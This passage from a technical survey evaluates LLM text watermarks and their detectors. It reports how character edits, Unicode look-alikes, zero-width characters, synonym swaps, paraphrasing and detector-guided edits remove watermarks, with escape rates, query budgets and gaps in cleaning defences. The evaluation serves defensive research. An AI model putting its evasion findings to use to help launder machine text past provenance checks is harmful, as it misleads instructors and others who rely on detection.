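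Unigram's fixed list is a disadvantage if the editor knows something about the watermark. In another test, Zhang and colleagues edited the tokens that were most overused in watermarked text, still without access to the detector. For OPT texts with 10% character edits, Unigram's escape rate rose from 8% to 27%, while the rates of the other four schemes rose by an average of about four percentage points. On LLaMA texts, targeted character edits hardly changed Unigram's escape rate, but targeted synonym substitutions raised it from 6% to 37%.

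### Thresholds and text length

The escape rates depend heavily on the detection threshold. Zhang and colleagues used the thresholds that each scheme's designers recommend for best accuracy but don't report the resulting false-positive rates (FPRs), so it is hard to compare schemes by escape rate. At an edit rate of 10%, fewer texts escaped detection with SynthID-Text than with KGW, although KGW had the higher AUC. KGW's threshold must therefore have been stricter relative to its scores.

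For KGW, the worked model gives an expected z-score of 4.40 after character edits to 10% of tokens. About 34% of texts would escape detection at a threshold of z = 4, somewhat more than the 22% measured, but only 2% would escape at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts.

Zhang and colleagues also varied text length from 50 to 200 tokens at an edit rate of 20%. Longer KGW and Unigram texts evaded detection less often, while the evasion rate for SynthID-Text stayed about the same or rose slightly. The z-test formula implies that longer texts are easier to detect because they need a smaller proportion of green tokens to pass, so they can lose more of them and still be detected. To reach z = 4 at γ = 0.5, a text needs 78% green tokens at a length of 50, 70% at 100 and 64% at 200. Zhang and colleagues instead say that longer texts need a greater proportion. A detector that compares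 an average score with a fixed threshold, as SynthID-Text's can, doesn't lower the required score for longer texts.

The clearest figures on length come from a test in French, with text from LLaMA. The table gives the share of texts that escaped.

| Watermark and edit rate | Characters, 100 tokens | Characters, 200 tokens | Synonyms, 100 tokens | Synonyms, 200 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
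| KGW, 10% | 12.1% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 0.4% |
| KGW, 50% | 98.2% | 91.4% | 92.6% | 70.6% |
| SynthID-Text, 10% | 15.4% | 9.7% | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| SynthID-Text, 50% | 100% | 100% | 95.4% | 98.8% |

With 10% of tokens edited, doubling the text length almost eliminated missed detections for KGW. With 50% edited, longer text helped little because too few positions kept their signal. French uses the Latin alphabet and puts spaces between words, so these results may not apply to Chinese or Japanese.

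The main results therefore come from texts short enough for a few errors to matter, which makes the watermarks look weaker than they would in an essay or article. The choice of models may make them look stronger. OPT-1.3B, a small model from 2022, produces less predictable text than newer models do. Text from a current chat model would probably start with a weaker signal and lose it after fewer edits.

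### How readers rated the edited text

In 2023, Kirchenbauer and colleagues expected that misspelling many words would severely degrade a text. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 people, five of them native English speakers, to rate 200 passages for grammar, correctness and fluency on a scale from 0 to 3. These are the average overall ratings:

| Text | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| Watermarked, unedited | 2.63 |
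| Paraphrased by a language model | 2.48 |
| Character edits | 2.24 |
| Synonyms | 1.26 |

Zhang and colleagues describe all five classes of character edit as visually imperceptible, but readers seem to have noticed something, since the grammar rating fell from 2.54 to 2.15 and the fluency rating from 2.72 to 2.34. Typos and missing letters are plainly visible, and some of the look-alikes in the paper's examples are accented letters, such as "š" for "s". A zero-width character or a Cyrillic "a" would be much harder to see, but the ratings aren't broken down by class.

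They don't separate edit rates either, so they can't show how many errors readers will tolerate. The averages imply that raters saw 33 unedited passages and 51 with character edits, so part of the difference could come from the passages themselves.

The low score for synonyms reflects the program's automatic choices more than synonyms in general. Even at an edit rate of 10%, its replacements raised the perplexity of OPT texts by 166%, compared with 116% for character edits. A careful human editor could replace words with far less damage to the text.

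Paraphrasing preserved quality best but removed fewer watermarks than character edits at a similar edit rate. When the paraphrasing model DIPPER was set to change roughly half the tokens, about 75% of KGW texts escaped detection, compared with 99% after character edits to half the tokens. Unigram on LLaMA was an exception, with 86% escaping after DIPPER and 83% after character edits.

### An independent benchmark of typos, misspellings and lowercase

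Liang and colleagues set every detector to an FPR of 1%, which makes their results easier to compare across schemes. Their typos replace letters within words, while their misspellings affect only words on a list of common mistakes. Lowercasing mainly affects names, abbreviations and the first words of sentences. The table gives the percentage of watermarked texts detected. The columns marked Qwen use scientific paper conclusions written by Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, while the OPT-1.3B and Llama 3 columns use continuations of web text.

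| Watermark | Unedited, Qwen | Lowercase, Qwen | Misspelled, Qwen | Typos, Qwen | Typos, OPT | Typos, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KGW | 99.3 | 83.1 | 91.5 | 22.2 | 78.8 | 34.0 |
| SynthID-Text | 99.8 | 85.6 | 92.8 | 32.1 | – | – |
| Unigram | 99.3 | 97.6 | 73.8 | 93.0 | 88.4 | 35.7 |
| Gumbel | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 95.6 | 85.2 | 55.6 |
| Key sequence | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 96.1 | 88.8 |
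| SIR | 97.8 | 42.0 | 56.0 | 32.0 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| DIP | 97.8 | 86.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 | – | – |
| Unbias | 98.0 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 3.3 | – | – |

"Key sequence", the scheme from Kuditipudi and colleagues, doesn't hash the preceding tokens, and neither does Unigram. Both did better than KGW after typos with all three models. When Liang and colleagues combined typos with exchanged words, KGW's detection rate was 65 percentage points lower than after a single kind of edit, while Unigram's was only 8 points lower.

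The strength of the original signal also matters. Gumbel sampling outperformed KGW in this test even though it hashed three preceding tokens. On unedited text from OPT, it detected nearly every passage from 20 tokens, while Unigram detected about half. Because each token provides so much evidence, a Gumbel detector can lose the signal at many positions and still detect the watermark.

A better detector can recover some of the loss. Entropy-weighted detection, which gives more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible, raised KGW's detection rate on Qwen text with typos from 22.2% to 47.2%.

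Liang and colleagues conclude that the ranking of schemes is consistent across models and datasets, but the gaps between schemes vary. After typos, Unigram led KGW by 71 percentage points on Qwen and by less than two on Llama. Part of the reason is that Llama's watermarks were weaker even before any edits, with a detection rate of 89.6% for KGW and 81.4% for Unigram.

The individual figures also need some caution, because Liang and colleagues don't report what share of letters or words their typos change. For the key-sequence scheme on Llama, detection rose from 79.0% without edits to 88.8% after typos. Random errors are unlikely to strengthen a watermark, so this difference probably comes from the sample or the settings.

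### Why the rankings disagree

The results differ most for DIP. Liang and colleagues detected 92% of DIP texts after adding typos, but Zhang and colleagues detected only 26% after editing one token in ten. The detection threshold explains part of this gap. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, DIP's AUC of 0.964 in Zhang and colleagues' test corresponds to a detection rate of about 59% at an FPR of 1%. Different models, text lengths and typo rates may explain the rest. The 92% is also unusual within Liang and colleagues' benchmark. Typos harmed DIP detection less than lowercasing or common misspellings did, but they were by far the most damaging of the three edits for KGW and SynthID-Text, which also hash earlier tokens.

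Unbias performed almost the same as DIP in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but in Liang and colleagues' *Watermark under Fire* the two are at opposite ends of the range (3% and 92%). The studies appear to have used different versions of Unbias. Liang and colleagues tested one that picks a single token and raises its probability to 1. Zhang and colleagues' settings match the version that removes half of the probability and doubles the rest.

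According to Liang and colleagues, *Mark My Words* (2023), an earlier benchmark, concluded that Unigram is not robust because it ignores context. Both newer studies, however, found it among the more robust schemes when letters change. This is consistent with the parameter tests in *Mark My Words*, where a wider context lowered robustness. However, the benchmark's comparison of fixed and context-dependent randomness left out the extreme case, used by Unigram, in which every position has the same random value.

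*Mark My Words* also ranks KGW above Gumbel sampling at low and moderate sampling temperatures, whereas Gumbel did better in *Watermark under Fire*. *Mark My Words* ranks watermarks by the number of tokens needed for detection, considering only settings that preserve quality and meet a minimum level of tamper resistance. At low and moderate temperatures, it uses a KGW bias of δ = 5, much stronger than the δ = 2 in *Watermark under Fire*. At a temperature of 1, where the model's choices are more random, Gumbel was slightly ahead in *Mark My Words* as well.

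These tests define "typo" differently. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025), which uses the *Mark My Words* setting, defines the typo test as replacing each character with its neighbour on the keyboard. Taken literally, that would make the text unreadable. *On Evaluating The Performance of Watermarked Machine-Generated Texts Under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) changes only some words, each with a set probability. "Swap" also varies in meaning, since Zhang and colleagues swap two letters and Liang and colleagues swap two words. Detection rates "after typos" are therefore comparable between studies only if the studies give the edit rate and the unit edited.

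### Benchmarks from 2026

Newer benchmarks put more weight on whether the edited text is still useful. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares six watermarks under paraphrasing, rewriting and token-level edits, but does not test character edits. It counts a removal as a success only if an automatic judge also rates the result as good enough. In one token-level test on KGW text from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 68% of the detected texts lost their watermark, but only 33% of all texts both lost it and passed the quality check. A similar rule would make results on character edits more informative, because a 99% escape rate matters less if half the words are misspelled.

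*EntroBench* (Qin, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight watermarking methods on seven tasks with three levels of entropy. No method performed consistently across the three levels, and common changes that users make without trying to remove a watermark could weaken it substantially.

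## Tests of text cleaning and of adversaries who adapt

In the experiments with random edits, the detector scored each text without cleaning it, but it can also clean the text first. If cleaning restores the original string, the tokenizer produces the same tokens as before the edit, and the watermark score recovers fully.

Cleaning can also weaken detection, because changing characters that the model wrote creates the same mismatch as an edit. In the 200-token worked example (expected z = 7.07), a cleaner that altered ten scattered tokens of an unedited text would lower the score to 6.36 at h = 1 and to 5.30 at h = 4.

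### What each kind of cleaning repairs

| Cleaning | Edits it reverses exactly | Legitimate text it can change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deleting invisible characters | Zero-width characters inside words | Joiners in Persian and Indic scripts, some emoji |
| Unicode normalization (NFKC) | Non-breaking spaces, full-width and styled letters | Superscripts, fractions, mathematical letters |
| Mapping look-alikes | Look-alikes that are on its list | Genuine Cyrillic and Greek |
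| Spell-checking | Typing errors, if it guesses the right word | Unusual names, dialect, technical terms, code |
| Optical character recognition (OCR) of the rendered text | Changes that don't show on the page, if it reads every character correctly | Anything it misreads, and the indentation of code |

Joiners are invisible characters that control whether neighbouring letters connect. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (UTS #39, 2026) gives the example of a Persian word that means "a letter" with a non-joiner and "names of" without it. In Sinhala, removing the joiner from "Sri Lanka" spoils the appearance of "Sri". For identifiers such as web addresses, the standard recommends allowing joiners only where they are needed. A text cleaner could use the same rule to decide which ones to keep. Many emoji also depend on joiners, and without them a family emoji appears as separate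 people.

The normalization form NFKC replaces stylistic variants of a character with the plain version. It turns the non-breaking spaces that some web editors insert into ordinary spaces, but it also turns 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". NFKC doesn't change code written entirely in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and symbols.

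*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector for AI-generated text whose cleaning pipeline also straightens curly quotation marks, strips accents, deletes every invisible format character and collapses white space. Straightening quotation marks would undo a common change made by word processors. But stripping accents turns "Dvořák" into "Dvorak", and collapsing white space destroys the indentation of a Python program.

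### Why normalization misses Cyrillic look-alikes

Unicode normalization leaves most look-alike letters unchanged, although it is sometimes listed as a remedy for them. It replaces a character only if Unicode's data gives an equivalent, and there is none for the Cyrillic "а" (U+0430), which Unicode treats as a different letter from the Latin "a". The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Frequently Asked Questions* explains why such letters keep separate codes, using the example of the Latin "B" and the Greek capital beta, which look the same in most fonts but have different lowercase forms.

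The confusables list of UTS #39 maps the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a". The blogger paultendo explains in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters* that this list is meant for testing whether two strings look alike, whereas normalization gives a character its standard form. NFKC converts a bold mathematical "I" to an ordinary capital "I", while the confusables list maps it to a lowercase "l". A cleaner that uses both will therefore produce different results depending on which it applies first.

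Mapping also damages genuine Cyrillic and Greek. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) uses a short table of 47 pairs. It would turn the Russian word "она" ("she") into a Latin "o", a Cyrillic "н" and a Latin "a". It would also change the Greek letter in "ρ = 0.03" to a "p", making the correlation look like a p-value. A cleaner that changes only words with letters from two scripts would leave both examples unchanged.

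### One word before and after cleaning

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the phrase "large language model" has one token per word. Replacing the first "g" in "language" with the phonetic symbol "ɡ" (U+0261) breaks the word into four tokens.

| Stage | Word | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the model wrote it | language | language |
| After the edit | lanɡuage | lan · ɡ · u · age |
| After deleting invisible characters | lanɡuage | lan · ɡ · u · age |
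| After NFKC | lanɡuage | lan · ɡ · u · age |
| After mapping look-alikes | language | language |

With a KGW watermark at h = 1, "language" and "model" both carried evidence. After the edit, the four pieces of "language" and the token "model" fill five positions, none of which carries evidence. Mapping restores the two original positions. If the word had also lost a letter, mapping would return a misspelled word, which the tokenizer would still split differently from the original.

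### How much of a text comes back

Zhang and colleagues report cleaning results only for edits designed with the cleaner in mind. For ordinary edits, the closest evidence comes from Shill and Nandi, who tested nine detectors that don't use watermarks. They edited human and AI text from the RAID and DetectRL collections, then cleaned it by deleting zero-width characters, replacing look-alike characters using their table, and applying NFKC.

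Text cleaning restored 97% of RAID documents byte for byte after zero-width characters were inserted. The rest differed only because NFKC normalization changed characters that were already in the original. This result should also hold for watermarked text.

Only 31% of the RAID documents with look-alikes came back exactly, because the table lacks one Cyrillic letter that can stand in for a capital "I". Each letter it misses leaves one damaged word, so a watermark would still recover most of its evidence. Shill and Nandi also tried the full confusables list, which has 1,861 mappings to ASCII characters:

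| Mapping table | Look-alikes reversed, RAID | Look-alikes reversed, DetectRL | Unedited RAID documents changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 47 pairs | 99.3% | 61.8% | 2.8% |
| Full UTS #39 list | 99.9% | 98.0% | 15.3% |

The short table does well on RAID because it covers the characters that RAID substitutes, so the DetectRL figure is a better guide to unfamiliar edits. The full list reverses more edits, but it also made four of the nine detectors flag more unedited human text. In a watermark detector, the more likely harm is a lower score for unedited watermarked text. A detector could avoid most of this drop by scoring both the raw and the cleaned text and using the higher score. To keep the total false-positive rate (FPR) at 1%, the threshold would then need to rise only from z = 2.33 to about 2.58.

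Cleaning can protect human authors too. When Shill and Nandi inserted zero-width characters into human text, one detector flagged 98% of the documents, and cleaning reduced this to 1%. A watermark with a fixed green list could have a milder version of this problem if the invisible character's token were green.

*No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) found that cleaning text with mapping combined with compatibility and white-space folding erased watermarks hidden in look-alike or invisible characters in every language tested. A provider that uses such a watermark alongside a token-keyed one would have to look for it before cleaning the text.

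### Edits chosen with feedback from the detector

Random edits to 10% of tokens removed the watermark from 39% of texts on average. When Zhang and colleagues used feedback from the detector to choose the edits, they removed it from about 65% of texts within the same 10% limit. An appendix gives the limit as 13% for what appear to be the same OPT results, so the comparison may slightly overstate how much the feedback helped.

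The benefit depends on how much access the adversary has. The table gives the percentage of texts that escaped detection after character edits, averaged over KGW, SynthID-Text, Unigram, DIP and Unbias.

| Queries to the detector | Average | KGW | SynthID-Text | Unigram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random edits) | 35 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 5,000 in total | 45 | 36 | 11 | 60 |
| 30,000 in total | 59 | 38 | 42 | 61 |
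| 50,000 in total | 65 | 50 | 42 | 66 |
| 10 for each text | 69 | 55 | 46 | 48 |
| 500 for each text | 92 | 91 | 88 | 80 |

The totals cover the training of a substitute detector, which the adversary can then reuse on any number of texts. The last two rows come from a separate test, and Zhang and colleagues don't state its model or edit limit. In that test, a single query per text gave a rate of 37%, close to the rate for random edits on OPT.

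For Unigram, 5,000 queries raised the escape rate from 8% to 60%, which is consistent with its use of a single fixed green list. The same number of queries against SynthID-Text gave no advantage over random edits.

### Cleaning when the adversary expects it

Zhang and colleagues then tested four defences against edits that combined several kinds of change and were adapted to the defence. Three of the defences used public software: LanguageTool for spell-checking, Tesseract for OCR and a standard Python module for normalization. The fourth deleted suspicious characters. The table gives the percentage of texts that escaped detection, first without the defence and then with it.

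| Defence | Average | KGW | SynthID-Text | Unigram |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spell-checking | 73.7 → 69.7 | 54.3 → 42.5 | 36.4 → 40.5 | 95.0 → 87.0 |
| Deletion | 72.9 → 63.2 | 45.1 → 30.3 | 46.0 → 33.1 | 97.8 → 76.1 |
| Normalization | 74.1 → 67.4 | 47.2 → 45.1 | 44.6 → 43.2 | 97.8 → 70.2 |
| OCR | 63.8 → 68.1 | 52.1 → 50.4 | 41.2 → 54.1 | 59.0 → 47.8 |

Deletion helped most, but it restored detection for only about one text in ten. Nearly all of the gain from normalization came from Unigram, and the other four schemes improved by about two percentage points or less. Normalization can't have replaced Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters, because the Python module provides the standard normalization forms but not the confusables list. OCR made detection worse on average, presumably because its reading errors damaged more tokens than it repaired.

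Li (2026), in *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking*, found even smaller gains against an adversary with full access to the detector. The texts came from Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 E4B and had up to 200 tokens, with a fairly weak watermark (δ = 1). Up to 5% of the words could change. These are the AUCs:

| Model and watermark | Unedited | Edited | Edited, with deletion | Edited, with normalization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
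| Qwen, KGW | 0.857 | 0.237 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Qwen, Unigram | 0.799 | 0.374 | 0.410 | 0.409 |
| Gemma, KGW | 0.894 | 0.336 | 0.362 | 0.373 |
| Gemma, Unigram | 0.857 | 0.461 | 0.489 | 0.495 |

Every AUC after editing is below 0.5, so an edited text usually scored lower than an unwatermarked one. Random edits would be unlikely to cause this. An adversary with full access can favour changes that turn green tokens red, so the worked model from the theory section underestimates the damage.

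### Does every fixed defence have a gap?

Zhang and colleagues argue that some kind of edit will get past any fixed defence. For example, a cleaner has to leave "now" and "not" alone because both are ordinary words, so changing one into the other survives cleaning. Lists of lookalike characters also have gaps. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo reports a scan of 23,317 characters in 230 fonts. Li adds that lengthening the list of characters to delete can erase meaning.

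But the argument doesn't establish how much an adversary must damage the text to exploit the gap. Replacing "now" with "not" changes the meaning of a sentence, and a defence that left adversaries only edits of this kind would still be useful. How much protection cleaning gives therefore depends on what the adversary knows and how much damage they will accept.

In Zhang and colleagues' test, the adversary knew which cleaner the detector used and had to get past only that one. Since the cleaners are public software, anyone can check what survives them without querying the watermark detector. Running several cleaners in sequence would be a harder test. A detector could also score five differently cleaned versions of a text and take the highest score, but keeping the total FPR at 1% would then require raising the threshold to about z = 2.88. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li tested such combinations.

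The damage to the text is also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues collected human ratings of random edits, but not of the mixed edits that defeated the cleaners. Li's 5% edits roughly doubled perplexity, which suggests that they were not subtle. In an earlier test, Li allowed perplexity to rise by at most 25%, and 110 of 128 texts did not change. With a limit of twice the original perplexity, nearly all the texts changed. Qwen3.8-27B, a language model used as a judge, compared these edited texts with the originals. It gave consistent answers on 103 pairs and chose the original in 95. A second judge, Gemma 4 E4B, rated most pairs as ties.

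The argument also assumes that the detector can output only "watermarked" or "not watermarked". An English essay with dozens of invisible characters, or with Cyrillic letters inside English words, shows signs of tampering whatever its watermark score. Shill and Nandi describe a classifier by Sai Teja and colleagues (2025) that uses the difference between the raw and cleaned text as such a sign. This check would have to tolerate some changes, since even the 47-pair table changed 2.8% of unedited RAID documents. It also wouldn't prove that a model wrote the text, and ordinary typing errors wouldn't trigger it.

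If only the provider can run the detector, adversaries can't use its results to choose their edits, and their average escape rate on OPT texts falls from 65% to 35%. They could still use public cleaners to find edits that are hard to reverse, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

Query limits are a weaker safeguard. Attacks using ten queries per text were more effective on average than those using a substitute detector built with 50,000, so a limit per text would have to be very strict, and the service would have to recognise slightly edited versions as the same text. A limit on total queries helps against substitutes, but attackers could split the queries across several accounts. Computing power is no obstacle, since choosing the edits took less than 30 seconds per text on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the detector returns a score. A yes-or-no answer reveals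 less, but it still shows whether an edited text escapes detection.

An instructor or editor who needs to check a text cannot use a private detector. The provider could give trusted users accounts, but an attacker could get feedback through any of those accounts.

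## Trials of watermarks keyed to characters and bytes

Two designs from October 2026 remove the tokenizer from detection, instead of cleaning the text before tokenizing it. The model still generates tokens, but the secret rule scores the bytes each token adds to the text, and anyone who receives the text has the same bytes.

### Scoring letters instead of tokens

Wang and Li introduce the idea with LetterMark, a toy scheme for alphabetic text. The key and the last four letters of the text determine a green list of letters. Suppose that "tea" is a candidate for the next token:

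1. A hash of the last four letters gives the green list e, a and t. The first letter of the candidate, "t", is green.
2. The window moves along by one letter, so that it ends in "t", and gives a new list. This list doesn't contain "e".
3. The window moves again and gives the list a, s and i. The last letter, "a", is green.

Two of the three letters in "tea" are green, so it scores 2/3. The watermarking code scores every candidate token this way and adds the bonus δ to the logits of the top-scoring fraction γ of tokens. The model then samples as usual.

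The detector slides the same window over the published letters and counts the green letters. The windows are the same whether the model wrote "tea" as one token or as "te" and "a", so the count doesn't change. A model with a different tokenizer can follow the same rule with the same key.

Earlier schemes also avoided tokens, but they changed the text after the model had written it. *Watermarking Text Generated by Black-Box Language Models* (2023) hashes each word to a 0 or a 1 and swaps in synonyms that hash to 1. Ordinary text has about as many zeros as ones, so a surplus of ones is evidence of the watermark. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) objects that this works only for words with several good synonyms, and that finding them with the language model BERT takes a lot of computation.

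*Embarrassingly Simple Text Watermarks* (2023) describes watermarks that change a text's characters but not its wording. One version replaces ordinary spaces with look-alike Unicode spaces. The mark survives editing as long as some of those spaces remain, but NFKC normalization would turn most of them back into ordinary spaces.

Hidden characters also work unevenly across languages. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* measured how many secret bits one character can carry in 40 language varieties, and found 7.09 for English but 2.14 for Khmer. Unicode has many look-alikes for Latin letters but few for Khmer or Lao ones. After a copy and paste that strips invisible characters, a detector needs about 2 characters of English text but 93 of Lao. The detector also needs the unmarked original for comparison, which an instructor wouldn't have.

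LetterMark and the two designs below watermark text through the model's choice of words, as KGW does, and add no unusual characters.

### ByteMark

Wang and Li use bytes in their full scheme because digits, punctuation and non-alphabetic scripts have them too. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text, an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte and a Cyrillic letter two. ByteMark has no green list of bytes. A keyed function F turns each byte b and its context c, the eight bytes before it, into a number between 0 and 1:

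u_b(c) = (first 64 bits of F(c, b)) / 2⁶⁴

A token's score R is the mean of u over its bytes. A token whose three bytes have u values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7 has an R of 0.6. Using the mean instead of the sum stops long tokens from scoring higher just because they have more bytes. The watermarking code adds δ = 2 to the logits of the quarter of the vocabulary with the highest R.

Decoding part of a character produces a placeholder, so ByteMark needs a table of the exact bytes each token contributes. All 35 tokenizers in Wang and Li's survey have a definite entry for every token number.

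The detector computes u for each byte of the text and, like KGW's, counts repeats only once. With m distinct pairs and a mean score of ū, the test statistic is

z = √(12m) × (ū − 1/2)

The 12 comes from the variance of a uniform random number between 0 and 1, which is 1/12. Wang and Li published details for 50 watermarked texts, which averaged 417 distinct pairs and had a median z of 4.81. At that length, the median corresponds to ū = 0.568, since √(12 × 417) = 70.7 and 70.7 × 0.068 = 4.81. The watermark shifts the average byte score only slightly, but the shift is detectable over hundreds of bytes.

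If a text has nothing to do with the key, its m scores behave like independent uniform numbers, and their sum follows the Irwin–Hall distribution. The probability that the sum is at most t is

F_m(t) = (1/m!) × Σ (−1)^j × C(m, j) × (t − j)^m

where j runs from 0 to the largest whole number not above t. For two bytes, the chance of a sum above 1.9 is 0.5%, while the normal approximation gives 1.4%. For 417 pairs the two almost agree, and a false-positive rate (FPR) of 1% corresponds to a threshold of about 2.33. The formula lets a detector set its threshold without a collection of human texts.

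The formula describes one text and a randomly drawn key, but a deployed detector uses one key on many texts. Wang and Li therefore scored human writing in English, Chinese and German under five keys, with each text cut to 400 characters. A threshold of z = 2 flagged 1.9% to 2.4% of texts in every collection, close to the theoretical 2.3%. When they also counted repeats, the rate rose to 4.0% for German and 5.1% for Chinese.

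In the tokenizer replacement experiment, ByteMark detected 99.5% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%, about the same as KGW with the right tokenizer and the same γ and δ. Text generation with ByteMark ran at 97.4% of the normal speed.

An FPR of 1% is lenient, and ByteMark's margin above the threshold is smaller than the 99.5% figure suggests. The 50 texts scored between 2.73 and 7.13, which is consistent with a normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1. If the scores follow that distribution, 99% of similar texts would pass a threshold of z = 2.33, but only 79% would pass z = 4.

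Spaces carry almost none of the watermark signal. Their mean score was 0.512, compared with 0.576 for letters and about 0.62 for digits and punctuation. This is probably because most English tokens that begin a word start with a space. At the end of a word, nearly all the plausible candidate tokens share the space and its score, so the bias can't favour one over another.

### ByteMark after edits and rewriting

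Wang and Li tested two simple edits on web-style text. ByteMark's AUC was at least 0.998 after they deleted 15% of the words, and at least 0.994 after they inserted random tokens equal to 15% of the text's length. KGW and SynthID-Text did about as well or slightly better.

Neither edit is a typing error or a look-alike character, the changes that a byte-keyed rule might be expected to handle best. A rough calculation suggests that ByteMark would gain little there either. Replacing one letter spoils the scores of that byte and the next eight, whose context includes it. Nine bytes are slightly less than two tokens of average length, and KGW with h = 1 also loses about two tokens. ByteMark does, however, avoid the extra tokens that dilute KGW's score.

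Rewriting by another model is harder. These are the AUCs after three rewriters had reworded texts from Pythia:

| Watermark | Parrot | DIPPER | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteMark | 0.969 | 0.750 | 0.835 |
| KGW | 0.979 | 0.864 | 0.899 |
| SynthID-Text | 0.980 | 0.704 | 0.792 |
| ByteMark, with a rewriter that adds the watermark again | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

In the first three rows, the rewriter adds no watermark. ByteMark does worse than KGW in all three, so changing the unit gives no protection against rewording. The last row assumes that the rewriter uses the same watermarking scheme and key. Detection recovers there because the rewriter adds a new watermark. A student's own essay would therefore also come back watermarked if the student asked such a model to polish it.

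### Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking

Li's design, Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking (TI-WM), first runs the text through a function called the canonicalizer, which deletes white space, zero-width characters and other invisible format characters. TI-WM then converts the remaining characters to bytes. For each byte, a hash of the key and the previous L bytes selects a green set, which contains a share γ of the 256 possible byte values. The main tests used L = 1.

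During generation, a token receives the bonus δ if more than half of its bytes are green. The detector counts the green bytes S among the T bytes it scores and computes

z = (S − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

Here p is the share of green bytes in unwatermarked text. It should equal γ on average over all keys, but a particular key can favour common letters, so Li estimates p from human writing.

The generator and the detector use the same canonicalizer, so it can't create the mismatches that cleaning can cause for a token-keyed watermark. If someone inserts zero-width characters into "watermark", the canonicalizer removes them, so the bytes and z are guaranteed to stay the same. In Li's test on Qwen texts, one zero-width character changed three tokens on average.

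For other local edits, Li proves that replacing r consecutive bytes with s bytes disturbs at most max(r, s) + L positions, namely the replaced bytes and the L bytes after them. Replacing a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter turns one byte into two, so at L = 1 it disturbs at most three positions. Replacing a straight apostrophe with a curly one turns one byte into three, so it disturbs at most four. By the same argument, with ByteMark's context of eight bytes, these edits disturb at most 10 and 11 positions.

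Each edit can reduce the number of green bytes by at most r + L, because any extra bytes can only add green ones. This gives a number of edits that a text is certain to survive. Suppose a text has 800 scored bytes, of which 480 are green, with p = 0.5. Its z is 5.66, and z = 4 requires 457 green bytes. Each one-byte substitution removes at most two green bytes, so z stays above 4 after any 11 substitutions.

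Few of Li's texts had a margin this large. With a limit of 200 tokens, most scored below 4 before any edits, and the median guarantee was zero substitutions. With a limit of 400 tokens, the median guarantee was 6 substitutions for Qwen3-8B and 12 for Gemma 4 E4B.

### Optimised edits

Li tested TI-WM against the same full-access adversary as KGW and Unigram, with limits of 5% and 30% of the words. The table compares TI-WM's AUCs with those of Unigram after cleaning by deletion. "Letters only" is a version of TI-WM that ignores all non-alphabetic characters.

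| Model and watermark | Unedited | 5% of words | 30% of words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, Unigram with deletion | 0.799 | 0.410 | 0.003 |
| Qwen, TI-WM | 0.754 | 0.530 | 0.080 |
| Qwen, TI-WM, letters only | 0.762 | 0.513 | 0.062 |
| Gemma, Unigram with deletion | 0.856 | 0.489 | 0.006 |
| Gemma, TI-WM | 0.848 | 0.664 | 0.113 |
| Gemma, TI-WM, letters only | 0.844 | 0.635 | 0.085 |

TI-WM's AUC fell less than Unigram's when 5% of words were edited, although it started slightly lower. On Qwen, its AUC was still only 0.530, so it ranked an edited watermarked text above an unwatermarked one only slightly more often than chance. With 2% of words edited, TI-WM's AUC was 0.069 higher than Unigram's on Gemma but only 0.028 higher on Qwen, where the confidence interval for the difference included zero.

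TI-WM had a bias of 1.25 and Unigram a bias of 1, so the comparison isn't quite even. On Qwen, both raised perplexity by about 5%. On Gemma, average perplexity more than doubled with TI-WM and rose by 19% with Unigram, though a few unusual texts can dominate Gemma's averages.

### Tokens, words, characters or bytes

To find out whether the unit itself matters, Li built four simplified watermarks that differ only in what they hash and score. All four used the same kind of hash, the same bias and a context of one unit. These are the AUCs before and after optimised edits to 5% of the words:

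| Unit | Qwen, unedited | Qwen, edited | Gemma, unedited | Gemma, edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token | 0.809 | 0.205 | 0.886 | 0.331 |
| Word | 0.793 | 0.214 | 0.886 | 0.308 |
| Character | 0.721 | 0.493 | 0.837 | 0.641 |
| Byte | 0.721 | 0.467 | 0.831 | 0.606 |

Watermarks keyed to small units held up much better than those keyed to large ones. Words did no better than tokens, even though splitting text into words needs no tokenizer, so independence from the tokenizer doesn't explain the gain. A more plausible explanation is that changing one letter turns a whole word into a different unit and also alters the context for the next word.

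Watermarks keyed to bytes did slightly worse than those keyed to characters. In unaccented English each character is one byte, but a Cyrillic look-alike is one character and two bytes. Bytes are more practical because there are only 256 of them and they can encode any script.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the unit, because a context of one word covers far more text than a context of one byte, and the character and byte versions were weaker before any edits.

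### Visible insertions and human text

The exact guarantee covers only characters that the canonicalizer deletes. When an adversary inserted punctuation, digits or emoji at up to 30% of the word boundaries, TI-WM's AUC on Qwen texts fell from 0.732 to 0.002. A reader would notice these insertions, but a program that filters training data might not detect them.

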